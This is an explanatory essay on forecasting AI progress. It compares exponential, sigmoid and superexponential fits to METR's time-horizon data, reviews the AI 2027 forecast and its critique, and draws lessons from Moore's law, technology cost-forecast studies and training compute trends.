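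METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling when the preprint came out on 9 February 2026. On 19 December it had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the interval included the ceiling. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon of 12 hours is 3.6 times the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview followed in May with at least 16 hours. Measurement error does not explain the gap, because the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours. METR's change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, does not explain it either, because a ceiling 55% higher would be 5 hours 10 minutes, still below that lower end.

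### Base models and reasoning as two sigmoids

Ge and colleagues had a second, more interesting argument. They suggest that METR's straight line comes from two technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid. The first is the base model, which improved as developers used more data and larger models until the cost became prohibitive. The second is reasoning, which took over just as the first was running out. Their formula is

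h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

where b is the sigmoid for base models and r the sigmoid for reasoning, which is zero for AI models that do not reason. Because the two parts multiply, their growth rates add up. The fit put the midpoint for base models at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026, which was then four months in the future.

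They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints. Each sigmoid adds about 1 to the growth rate before its midpoint and nothing afterwards, so the product grows at rate k at first, k − 1 after the first midpoint, and so on down to zero. This simplified curve can only slow down, whereas METR's trend became steeper in 2024. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because the 1 in the brackets means that reasoning contributes nothing until it arrives, then adds to the growth rate, then levels off.

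Under this account, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep coming. Ge and colleagues think we cannot tell from the data whether another is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the technology. Their projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. If horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached about 4 hours in February 2026 and 7 hours in July. Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of both projections before they were expected to diverge.

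Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They did show that another reasonable-looking method moves the midpoint from the indefinite future to the recent past. But they also wrote that the data did not support exponential growth even in the short term, and data from the next few months did support it. *Position*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, repeats the sentence about the short term in its abstract, and the title has changed from a question in the preprint to a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

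### Four curves that fit equally well

A fairer comparison fits every curve in the same way. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did this with a single statistical model of METR's test results. Like Nguyen and Fithian's later analysis, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random amount, since tasks of equal length are not equally hard. Ability follows one of four curves over time. A straight line makes the time horizon grow exponentially, a parabola makes it grow faster than that, a power law can make it grow faster or slower than exponentially, and a saturating curve makes it level off.

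Moss compared the curves by a form of cross-validation that predicts each result from all the others. The four scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. The forecasts differed by years:

| Curve for ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% range for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
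| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Parabola | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used it to mark AI that can take over programming. That is 1,500 times as long as one month, or 10.6 doublings. On the straight line, each doubling takes 4.3 months, so going from one month to 125 years takes almost four years. On the parabola, it takes about two. Each range in the table covers uncertainty about one curve's parameters, assuming that curve is the right one.

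Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, like von Foerster's. The Bayesian analysis started with a rough guess at that date, and the data barely changed it, so METR's results contain practically no information about when, or whether, such a date would come. They contain slightly more information about a slowdown, because the fitted power law bent upward, which gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. But the saturating curve fitted just as well, so this conclusion depends on which family of curves one starts with.

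A METR researcher replied that the measurements go back to 2019 and that some of the four curves would probably fit the older measurements badly. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When Moss added the older AI models, the scores moved closer together, to within about three points. None of the four smooth curves fit the data well around the bend in 2024.

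Moss's main data ended with GPT-5.2, which METR measured just before Claude Opus 4.6, so the dates for month-long tasks would probably be earlier with newer results. Moss also treated the human completion times as exact, and warned that allowing for their errors could matter a lot. When ErnestScribbler later allowed for them, the intervals for individual horizons became 14% wider and the doubling time hardly changed.

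### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Moss also claimed that METR overstates what AI models can do with 80% reliability by about a factor of ten. The argument depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an AI model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. Half of the real tasks of that length are easier, and its chance on them is 99%. The other half are harder by the same amount on the logistic scale, and its chance on them is 17%. Its average success rate is then 58%. The hard tasks lower the average much more than the easy ones raise it, because no chance can exceed 100%. At the 50% level the two effects cancel, so the 50% horizon is unaffected.

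Moss called the horizon for a task of average difficulty "typical" and the horizon for a randomly chosen task "marginal". A user who hands over a random task needs to know the marginal horizon. METR had reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal horizon of less than one minute.

METR's staff agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one but denied that they had calculated the typical one. METR fits its logistic curve to all the tasks of a given length, easy and hard together. If the tasks vary a lot in difficulty, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which shortens the 80% horizon, so the curve already accounts for much of this variation. Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but did not think it was quite marginal either.

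The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were still far apart. METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's was 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian version that also calculated the marginal horizon, and its results for recent AI models were about twice as high as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the human times for real differences in difficulty. Moss's single figure for the spread also includes errors in the times that METR estimated rather than measured.

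This disagreement affects the dates less than the choice of curve does, because it shifts the whole line without changing its slope. In Moss's results, switching from typical to random tasks delays 80% success on month-long tasks by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve. The disagreement matters more when deciding what to hand over to an AI model today.

### AI 2027 and growth that gets easier

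The best-known argument for faster-than-exponential growth accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its supporting forecast estimated when AI would match the best human programmers at AI research while working much faster and more cheaply. The forecast gave about 40% weight each to an exponential curve and a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the 80% time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

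If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks to nothing and the total approaches 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. The forecast's central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

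H = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58.

This is von Foerster's population formula with an exponent of 6.58 instead of 0.99. The next table compares it with steady doubling every 4.5 months.

| Time since the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (about five working years) |
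| 3 years 9 months | 256 hours | infinite |

The authors chose the curve mainly because long tasks may not need many more skills than medium ones. They guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. They also cited the faster growth METR had seen since 2024 and the idea that an AI better than people at everything should have an unlimited time horizon, though they were unsure about this last reason.

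They then added a second mechanism, in which AI models speed up AI research as they improve. This makes every curve in the forecast accelerate, including the one labelled exponential. In one version of the forecast, leaving out this feedback made the median date four years later.

### The critique of the AI 2027 curve

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, accepted that growth might be faster than exponential but found little support for this particular curve. The date of infinity depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% figure. The starting horizon and the target make no difference to it. An AI model that began at a billionth of a second and had to reach a trillion years would still arrive within the same 45 months. Another reader tested the published code by lowering the starting point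 from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The original version also held the 10% fixed, with no allowance for error, although few numbers in the forecast mattered more.

titotal also ran the formula for AI-assisted research backwards. It implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up research by only 3–30%. In another test, titotal fitted two accelerating curves with three parameters each to METR's data. They matched the past almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other had reached only a few months by then. titotal preferred METR's plain exponential, since 11 points cannot determine a curve with six or more parameters. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader of the code describes setting the chance of superexponential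 growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.

The forecast's authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the forecast's usual results. They also withdrew the argument that progress is accelerating because companies now release AI models sooner after training them. As titotal had pointed out, longer delays for the older models would mean that true progress was slower than the release dates suggest. The authors stood by their main conclusion that AI might match the best programmers by 2027, and put the chance of this above 10% even without any built-in acceleration. They found titotal's alternative curve less plausible than their own. They also argued that the case for doublings getting easier is stronger at long horizons, because going from 100 years to 1,000 seems easier than going from one day to ten.

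The underlying disagreement is about how to handle a factor that nobody can measure yet. The authors wanted to include every influence they believed in and guess its size, because leaving one out amounts to guessing that it is zero. titotal thought that guessed parameters let forecasters build their conclusion into the calculation without noticing. Both risks are real, but if guesses determine the result, the forecast is evidence of what its authors believe, and the curve's close match to past data adds very little evidence.

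### Evidence on acceleration since 2025

The argument's claim that each doubling gets easier can be tested, because it is a claim about the tasks. It implies that difficulty for AI models rises more and more slowly as tasks get longer. The curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted flattens between 2 and 30 minutes but is almost straight above that. If each doubling were 10% easier than the last, the sixth doubling after 30 minutes, which ends at 32 hours, would be only about 60% as hard as the first. The almost straight line is evidence against that, although METR has few long tasks and the argument is mostly about tasks of weeks and years.

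The evidence from time horizons is mixed. A commenter on tdo's post read the circulated *AI 2027* graph as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading AI model at the time, was 42 minutes, so on that reading the graph was almost six times too high. The 10% rule without the extra speed-up from AI research gives about 65 minutes after nine months, and steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 60. Both are moderately too high, and the difference between them is far too small to measure.

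METR's November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), as Faisal reports. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an earlier fit of 129 days (4.2 months), with an interval from 104 to 158 days. The new figure lies inside that interval, so it could reflect the same steady growth. It also fits the accelerating curve, because doublings that start at 4.5 months and shorten by 10% each time average 3.7 months over the first five. Distinguishing steady from accelerating growth will take several more doublings on a task suite that can measure them.

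METR's assessment of Anthropic now provides some evidence for the feedback from AI research, though METR was partly guessing at the cause. Fitting a curve to the time horizons cannot provide this kind of direct evidence about the mechanism.

### What can decide when the data cannot

A known limit can rule out a curve that fits the data well, as the limit on births did for von Foerster's hyperbola. Benchmark scores have a limit of 100%, so a sigmoid is the natural curve for them.

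Fitting a sigmoid without such knowledge can give absurd results. *AI 2027*'s forecasters needed to know when AI models would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning research tasks, and they assumed a maximum score of 2.0. titotal instead fitted a sigmoid to the scores so far without assuming a maximum, and the curve showed AI models already close to their maximum, at about 0.5. The forecasters replied that METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, so higher scores were plainly possible. titotal had not believed the fit either, and had made it to show that the data could not determine the maximum. The forecasters estimated the dates in their final forecast by judgement, using their fitted curve only as a guide.

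No one has worked out a comparable limit for time horizons. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI with fully general abilities could technically have an infinite time horizon. People who expect a plateau often rely instead on the general rule that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Scott Alexander agrees with the rule in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but objects that it can't be used to predict when growth will slow.

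Alexander's examples are forecasters who expected a trend to flatten around the time they made their forecasts. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling. Official forecasts of solar power expected new installations to level off, year after year, while they kept growing. His top example is Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, because the next AI model that METR measured scored far above it. This is harsh on researchers who said they were not forecasting, but the curve did fail in the way he describes. Von Foerster made the opposite mistake, so a list of plateaus predicted too early does not show that predicting a plateau is usually wrong.

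Alexander thinks the best way to predict a trend is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate where an epidemic will end. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which improved quickly and then reached its limit. An engineer could have calculated that ramjets reach a maximum of around 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues describe base models and reasoning in a similar way, with one sigmoid taking over from another until no successor arrives. In AI, forecasters know what data centres cost but do not know how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

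For a process that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted already. If a trend is a years old, the chance that it continues for at least x more years is

a / (a + x).

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so in 2026 the trend was seven years old. The formula gives it an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two.

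The answer depends on when the trend began, which is often in dispute. If the relevant trend is the faster one that started in 2024, it was about two years old, and its chance of ending within two more years was 50%. Lindy's law does worse on the population data. Von Foerster believed that his law had held for almost 2,000 years, so the chance of it failing within the next 35, as it did, was under 2%. If the hyperbola began only around 1700, as Yakovenko found, the chance rises to about 12%. Lindy's law is a useful check on anyone who is confident that a trend will stop next year, but a forecaster who knows something about the causes should use that knowledge instead.

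Kwa and colleagues expected that training AI models to work on long tasks, and eventually having AI do the research, would probably speed up the growth in AI time horizons, and that limits on computing power could slow it. According to Alexander, forecasters who study the inputs to AI progress think developers can keep expanding them at the current rate for another few years. If time horizons kept doubling every four months for three more years and then levelled off, they would grow about 500-fold, from a working week to roughly ten working years. A plateau would therefore change the practical forecast only if it began before AI models reached the task lengths that people care about.

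## Carrying the line forward: Moore's law, its variants and AI training compute

Moore's law is the best-known exponential trend that lasted. For several decades from the 1970s, the number of transistors on leading computer chips doubled about every two years. But Gordon Moore's first forecast had a different rate, and people later used his name for trends in quantities he had not forecast. Moore's law led researchers to test how well similar trends predict advances in other technologies. Their results show how much error to expect in forecasts of AI progress.

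### Moore's forecast and its revision

In 1965 Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, but only up to a point, because complex chips were more often faulty. In any given year, therefore, a certain number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore forecast that this number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

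Moore drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The line began with a single transistor in 1959, and doubling that every year for sixteen years gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 in 1975. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* quotes him calling the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

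Other figures in Moore's article implied slower growth. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) noted that, on Moore's cost curves, the number of components per circuit that made each component cheapest was about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. That is a doubling every 15 or 16 months, which would give about 10,700 components in 1975, roughly a sixth of Moore's forecast.

When Moore reviewed his forecast in 1975, his newest example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. His chart showed it with about 32,000 components, but his calculations assumed 64,000. If 32,000 is right, the number of components per chip had doubled 15 times in 16 years instead of 16, so the forecast was still very good. But the result depended heavily on the choice of chip. Intel stopped making this one after a few months, and its 8080 processor, from about the same time, had only 4,500 transistors.

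Moore also worked out where the growth had come from. Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed components 32 times more densely, which together explained a 640-fold increase. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to clever circuit design, such as better ways of isolating components, and thought that engineers had nearly exhausted it. Without that factor, the number of components per chip would have doubled every 21 months over the 16 years. Moore forecast that it would be doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

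This forecast held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and doubling every two years would have given 52 million in 2000. The Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million, about 20% fewer after 14 doublings. But Moore had changed his definition between 1965, when he counted the components on chips with the lowest cost per component, and 1975, when he counted those on the most complex chips. His 1979 chart showed that most chips were ten to a thousand times less complex than the most complex ones.

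The growth between 1971 and 2000 was uneven. Tuomi found that transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled every 22 months in the first decade, about every 33 months after the 80386 of the 1980s, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. Counts then jumped because Intel began to put fast memory on the same chip, which took the Celeron from 7.5 to 19 million transistors within a few months in 1998. The two-year version of Moore's law was nearly right over the 29 years, so Tuomi's conclusion that the law had never been valid is too harsh on it. But transistor counts grow 44-fold in ten years if they double every 22 months, and only 5-fold if they double every 54 months, so a forecaster who relied on one decade's rate could have been far wrong about the next.

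The trend also depends on the date given to each chip. Manufacturers introduced 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi points out that dating them by peak sales would place them around 1983. With a doubling every two years, that seven-year difference is three and a half doublings, or a factor of 11. An analyst who can choose between such dates for each chip can make almost any record appear to follow a straight trend line.

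### One name for several trends

The popular version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore said he never used. According to him, a colleague at Intel arrived at it by combining the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs through per second. If processing power is proportional to transistors times clock speed, the growth rates add:

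1/18 = 1/24 + 1/72.

Processing power therefore doubles every 18 months if transistor counts double every 24 months and clock speed every 72 months.

People later applied the 18-month figure to the transistor count itself, even on Intel's website, and then to the total power of computers and the price of computing. Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others. The 18-month version was clearly wrong for transistors. Doubling every 18 months from 2,250 transistors in 1971 gives 1.5 billion in 2000, 35 times the Pentium 4's count.

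The trends also slowed at different times:

| Quantity | Earlier growth | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years from the 1970s | Intel put its pace at about two and a half years in 2015 |
| Clock speed | Rose about a thousandfold between the early 1970s and the early 2000s | Stalled at 3–4 billion cycles a second around 2004 |
| Computations per joule of energy | Doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 | Doubling time rose to more than two and a half years |
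| Cost per transistor | Fell steadily for decades | Stopped falling around 2012 by some analysts' estimates, which Intel disputed |

Clock speed stalled because of heat. The power a transistor uses is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink all its dimensions by a factor k, lower the voltage by the same factor and raise the clock speed by k, each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many fit into the same area, the chip gets no hotter. By the mid-2000s, engineers could not lower the voltage much further without transistors leaking too much current. With V fixed, shrinking transistors and raising the clock speed by k multiplies the heat per unit of area by k², so it about doubles for k = 1.4. Chipmakers kept adding transistors but used them to build several processors on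 one chip instead of a single faster one.

Someone who had extended "Moore's law" from 2000 would therefore have been roughly right about transistors and badly wrong about clock speed. For AI, the most relevant version is computing power per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But it hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

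### How planning helped the trend continue

Moore's law may have lasted partly because the industry planned around it. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many companies, which must start work years ahead. Each company can use a shared forecast to see what the others will need and when. The industry published such a forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which by 2001 extended to 2016. Mollick (2006) describes how predictions based on Moore's law became production goals, and how meeting those goals then seemed to confirm the law. He adds that the law's record was less impressive than its reputation.

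Tuomi doubts that the forecast drove the industry and attributes the growth to unusual economic conditions that let manufacturers sell every chip they could make. In the late 1960s, chips fell short of Moore's line because nobody could design enough products that used so many components. Calculators and memory chips solved the problem, since both were simple to design and sold in large numbers. Microprocessors then let chipmakers pass much of the design work to their customers, who wrote software for a general-purpose chip. Tuomi also notes that the 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term microprocessor forecasts on a doubling every three years. Because companies can revise such a plan when they fall behind, it is weaker evidence for a law of growth than a fixed forecast would be.

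Both explanations limit how far the trend can be extended. A target helps only while meeting it is physically possible and customers pay for the result. For example, the industry could coordinate on making transistors smaller, but no shared goal could keep clock speeds rising.

### Testing the method on dozens of technologies

Moore's law is a biased sample of one, because people remember it because it lasted. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested exponential trends more widely, using yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years.

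They compared six formulas. The generalised version of Moore's law makes cost y fall exponentially with time t:

y = Be^(−mt).

Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost depend on x, the total number of units produced so far:

y = Bx^(−w).

Of the others, one used the current year's production, another used total production with a one-year delay, and a third used both current and total production. The sixth, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined time with total production.

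Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. For each of several past years, they fitted every formula to the data up to that year, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well, but its forecasts had large, erratic errors, a sign of overfitting, so they dropped it. Wright's law did best overall, with Moore's law close behind. The errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so knowing the technology helped a forecaster more than choosing the best formula.

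Errors grew with the length of the forecast, and the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year. For example, Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast an electricity cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of five or more.

Moore's and Wright's laws forecast about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. If total production to date is x = Ae^(gt), then t = ln(x/A)/g, and putting this into Moore's formula gives Wright's, with w = m/g. For example, if cost falls at a rate of 0.10 a year and production grows at 0.30, then w = 1/3, and each doubling of total production multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.79. The two laws give the same forecasts as long as production keeps growing at that rate. If yearly production stops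 growing, costs keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more and more slowly under Wright's. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases the two laws' errors had the same sign and similar sizes. Agreement between their forecasts is therefore little reason for extra confidence.

AI forecasts have the same ambiguity. A trend fitted to release dates assumes that progress depends on time, but spending, computing power and research effort have all grown over the same period. If progress depends on those inputs, it will slow when their growth slows, and we can't tell from the past record by how much.

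### How fast forecast errors grow

Nagy and colleagues treated each cost as scatter around a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which every shock has a lasting effect. Their formula for the forecast error applies to any such series. Let y be the logarithm of the quantity, μ its drift per year, and n a random shock with standard deviation σ:

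y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

The forecaster has m past steps and wants to predict τ steps ahead. The estimated drift is (y(t) − y(t−m))/m, and the forecast adds τ times that estimate to the latest value. It can go wrong in two ways:

1. The past shocks make the estimated drift wrong. The estimate contains the average of m shocks, so its variance is σ²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², giving σ²τ²/m.
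2. New shocks arrive during the forecast period. The sum of τ independent shocks has variance σ²τ.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

For short forecasts, most of the error comes from new shocks. When the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back (τ > m), most of it comes from uncertainty about the drift. A longer record reduces the error from the drift, provided that the drift was constant throughout.

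Suppose a forecaster uses six years of data to forecast four years ahead, and the shocks have σ = 0.4, about 50% a year. The variance of the forecast error is 0.16 × (4 + 16/6) ≈ 1.07, so the standard deviation is 1.03, a factor of e^1.03 ≈ 2.8 either way. For a quantity that doubles every 196 days, like METR's time horizons over 2019–2025, a factor of 2.8 is one and a half doublings, so the forecast date is typically off by about ten months. If the forecaster used only the last two years of data, perhaps because the trend seemed to have changed at the start of that period, the factor would be 4.

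This is a typical error, and about a third of forecasts would miss by more. If the forecaster knew σ exactly, the 95% range would be a factor of 7.6 either way. With only six past steps to estimate σ from, the range widens to a factor of about 14.

An ordinary straight-line fit gives a much narrower range on the same data. It assumes the points scatter independently around a fixed line, and a line fitted to seven yearly points of a random walk passes close to most of them. The estimated variance of the scatter averages only 0.6σ², so the typical scatter here is 0.31. The usual formula gives a typical forecast error of a factor of 1.7 four years ahead. If the series is a random walk, the fitted line's typical error is actually a factor of 3.0, so the stated range is about half as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies that found the same problem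 with ranges based on how well a formula fits past data.

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each from only five past steps. The errors grew with forecast length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attributed this to correlated shocks, in which one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. Once they added a correlation estimated from the same errors, the formula matched the data at nearly every forecast length. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 steps, the longest history that enough of the records covered.

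The test somewhat favoured the method. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster early in those records would not have known which ones to drop. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to test this.

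Their solar forecast starts from module prices that had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 years, with yearly shocks of 0.15. If that trend continued from 2013, modules would be 5.5 times cheaper by 2030. With correlated shocks, the typical error is a factor of 2.8, which leaves about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If the shocks were independent, the chance would be about 1%.

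Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Milk production costs in the United States fell by 2% a year with shocks of 0.02, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84 a year in log units, with shocks of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a power law to this relationship. A doubling time of 196 days is a growth rate of 1.29 a year in log units, faster than any technology in their data. At that rate, the straight line gives shocks of σ ≈ 1.0 and the power law gives σ ≈ 0.6. The two formulas roughly agree within the data but differ widely beyond it, like the curves fitted to world population.

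METR's chart suggests that a σ of 1.0 is too high. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential with an R² of at least 0.96 to horizons that grew 1,800-fold, so the scatter around it was at most about 0.4 in log units. By a rough calculation, a random walk with yearly steps would scatter that little around its fitted line if σ were about 0.65. The next table shows how the typical error of a four-year forecast from a six-year record depends on these assumptions.

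| Assumption | Typical error, either way | Typical error in the date, at a 196-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scatter around a fixed line (the range from an ordinary fit) | factor of 1.7 | 5 months |
| Random walk, σ = 0.4 | factor of 2.8 | 10 months |
| Random walk, σ = 0.4, correlated shocks | factor of 3.7 | 12 months |
| Random walk, σ = 0.6 | factor of 4.8 | 15 months |
| Random walk, σ = 1.0 | factor of 13 | 24 months |

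The second row of the table gives an 80% range (1.28 standard deviations either way) about two years wide, almost the same width as Kwa and colleagues' interval for month-long tasks. But their interval left out future changes in the trend, and adding future shocks as an independent source of error would widen it to nearly three years. None of these ranges allows for a lasting change in the drift, such as the one that may have happened in 2024.

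### Three estimates of how fast training compute grows

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters extrapolate it because it is one of the main inputs to AI progress. The best-known early estimate came from Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI. In 2018 they reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given about sixfold growth over the same period.

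Their series had only a few landmark systems and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system that used far more compute than most of its contemporaries. An unusually high last point makes a fitted line steeper. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who later founded Epoch AI, studied 123 systems and estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and about every 20 months before that, close to the pace of Moore's law.

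Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. The differences add up quickly:

| Estimate | Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2017 | a few landmark systems of any kind | 3.4 months | 2.4 million-fold |
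| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 2010–2022 | 123 notable systems | about 6 months | 4,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | since 2020 | language models with the most training compute | 5.2 months | 16,000-fold |

Each estimate covers a different group of systems, so these figures do not show that growth slowed and then sped up again. A set of notable systems includes many modest ones, and its trend depends partly on which models researchers choose to list. The largest language models are a narrower group, and their growth reflects how much a few companies are willing to spend.

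Extending the 2018 trend would have given absurd results within a few years. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run by then would have used more than 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, compute doubled about every eight months, which is slower than any of the three estimates because AlphaGo Zero is an unusually high starting point.

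### Limits on the growth of training compute

Training compute can grow through more chips, better chips or longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, that gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold growth, so most of the growth comes from extra spending. If costs kept rising at that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would be followed by one that costs $150 billion four years later. The trend can continue only as long as investors are willing to pay for it, and the chart of past compute does not measure their willingness.

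Longer training runs will not add to compute growth indefinitely. Epoch AI found that the time spent training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, doubling every 6.5 months. Over three years, it would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

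The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of new computing power doubles every year. A share of 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years, so at least one of the two growth rates has to change before then.

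For the next year or two, though, a forecaster can look at construction plans. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must commit to one long before they use it. The largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Such plans can slip or change, but they are evidence about the future that the fitted line leaves out.

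### When the compute figures are guesses

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so many points on a compute chart are outsiders' estimates. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's statement that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes both reinforcement learning and the initial training on text. A reply to that post points out that because the statement covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones may have used more.

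Outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute before. Willison (2025) added a correction to an article after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

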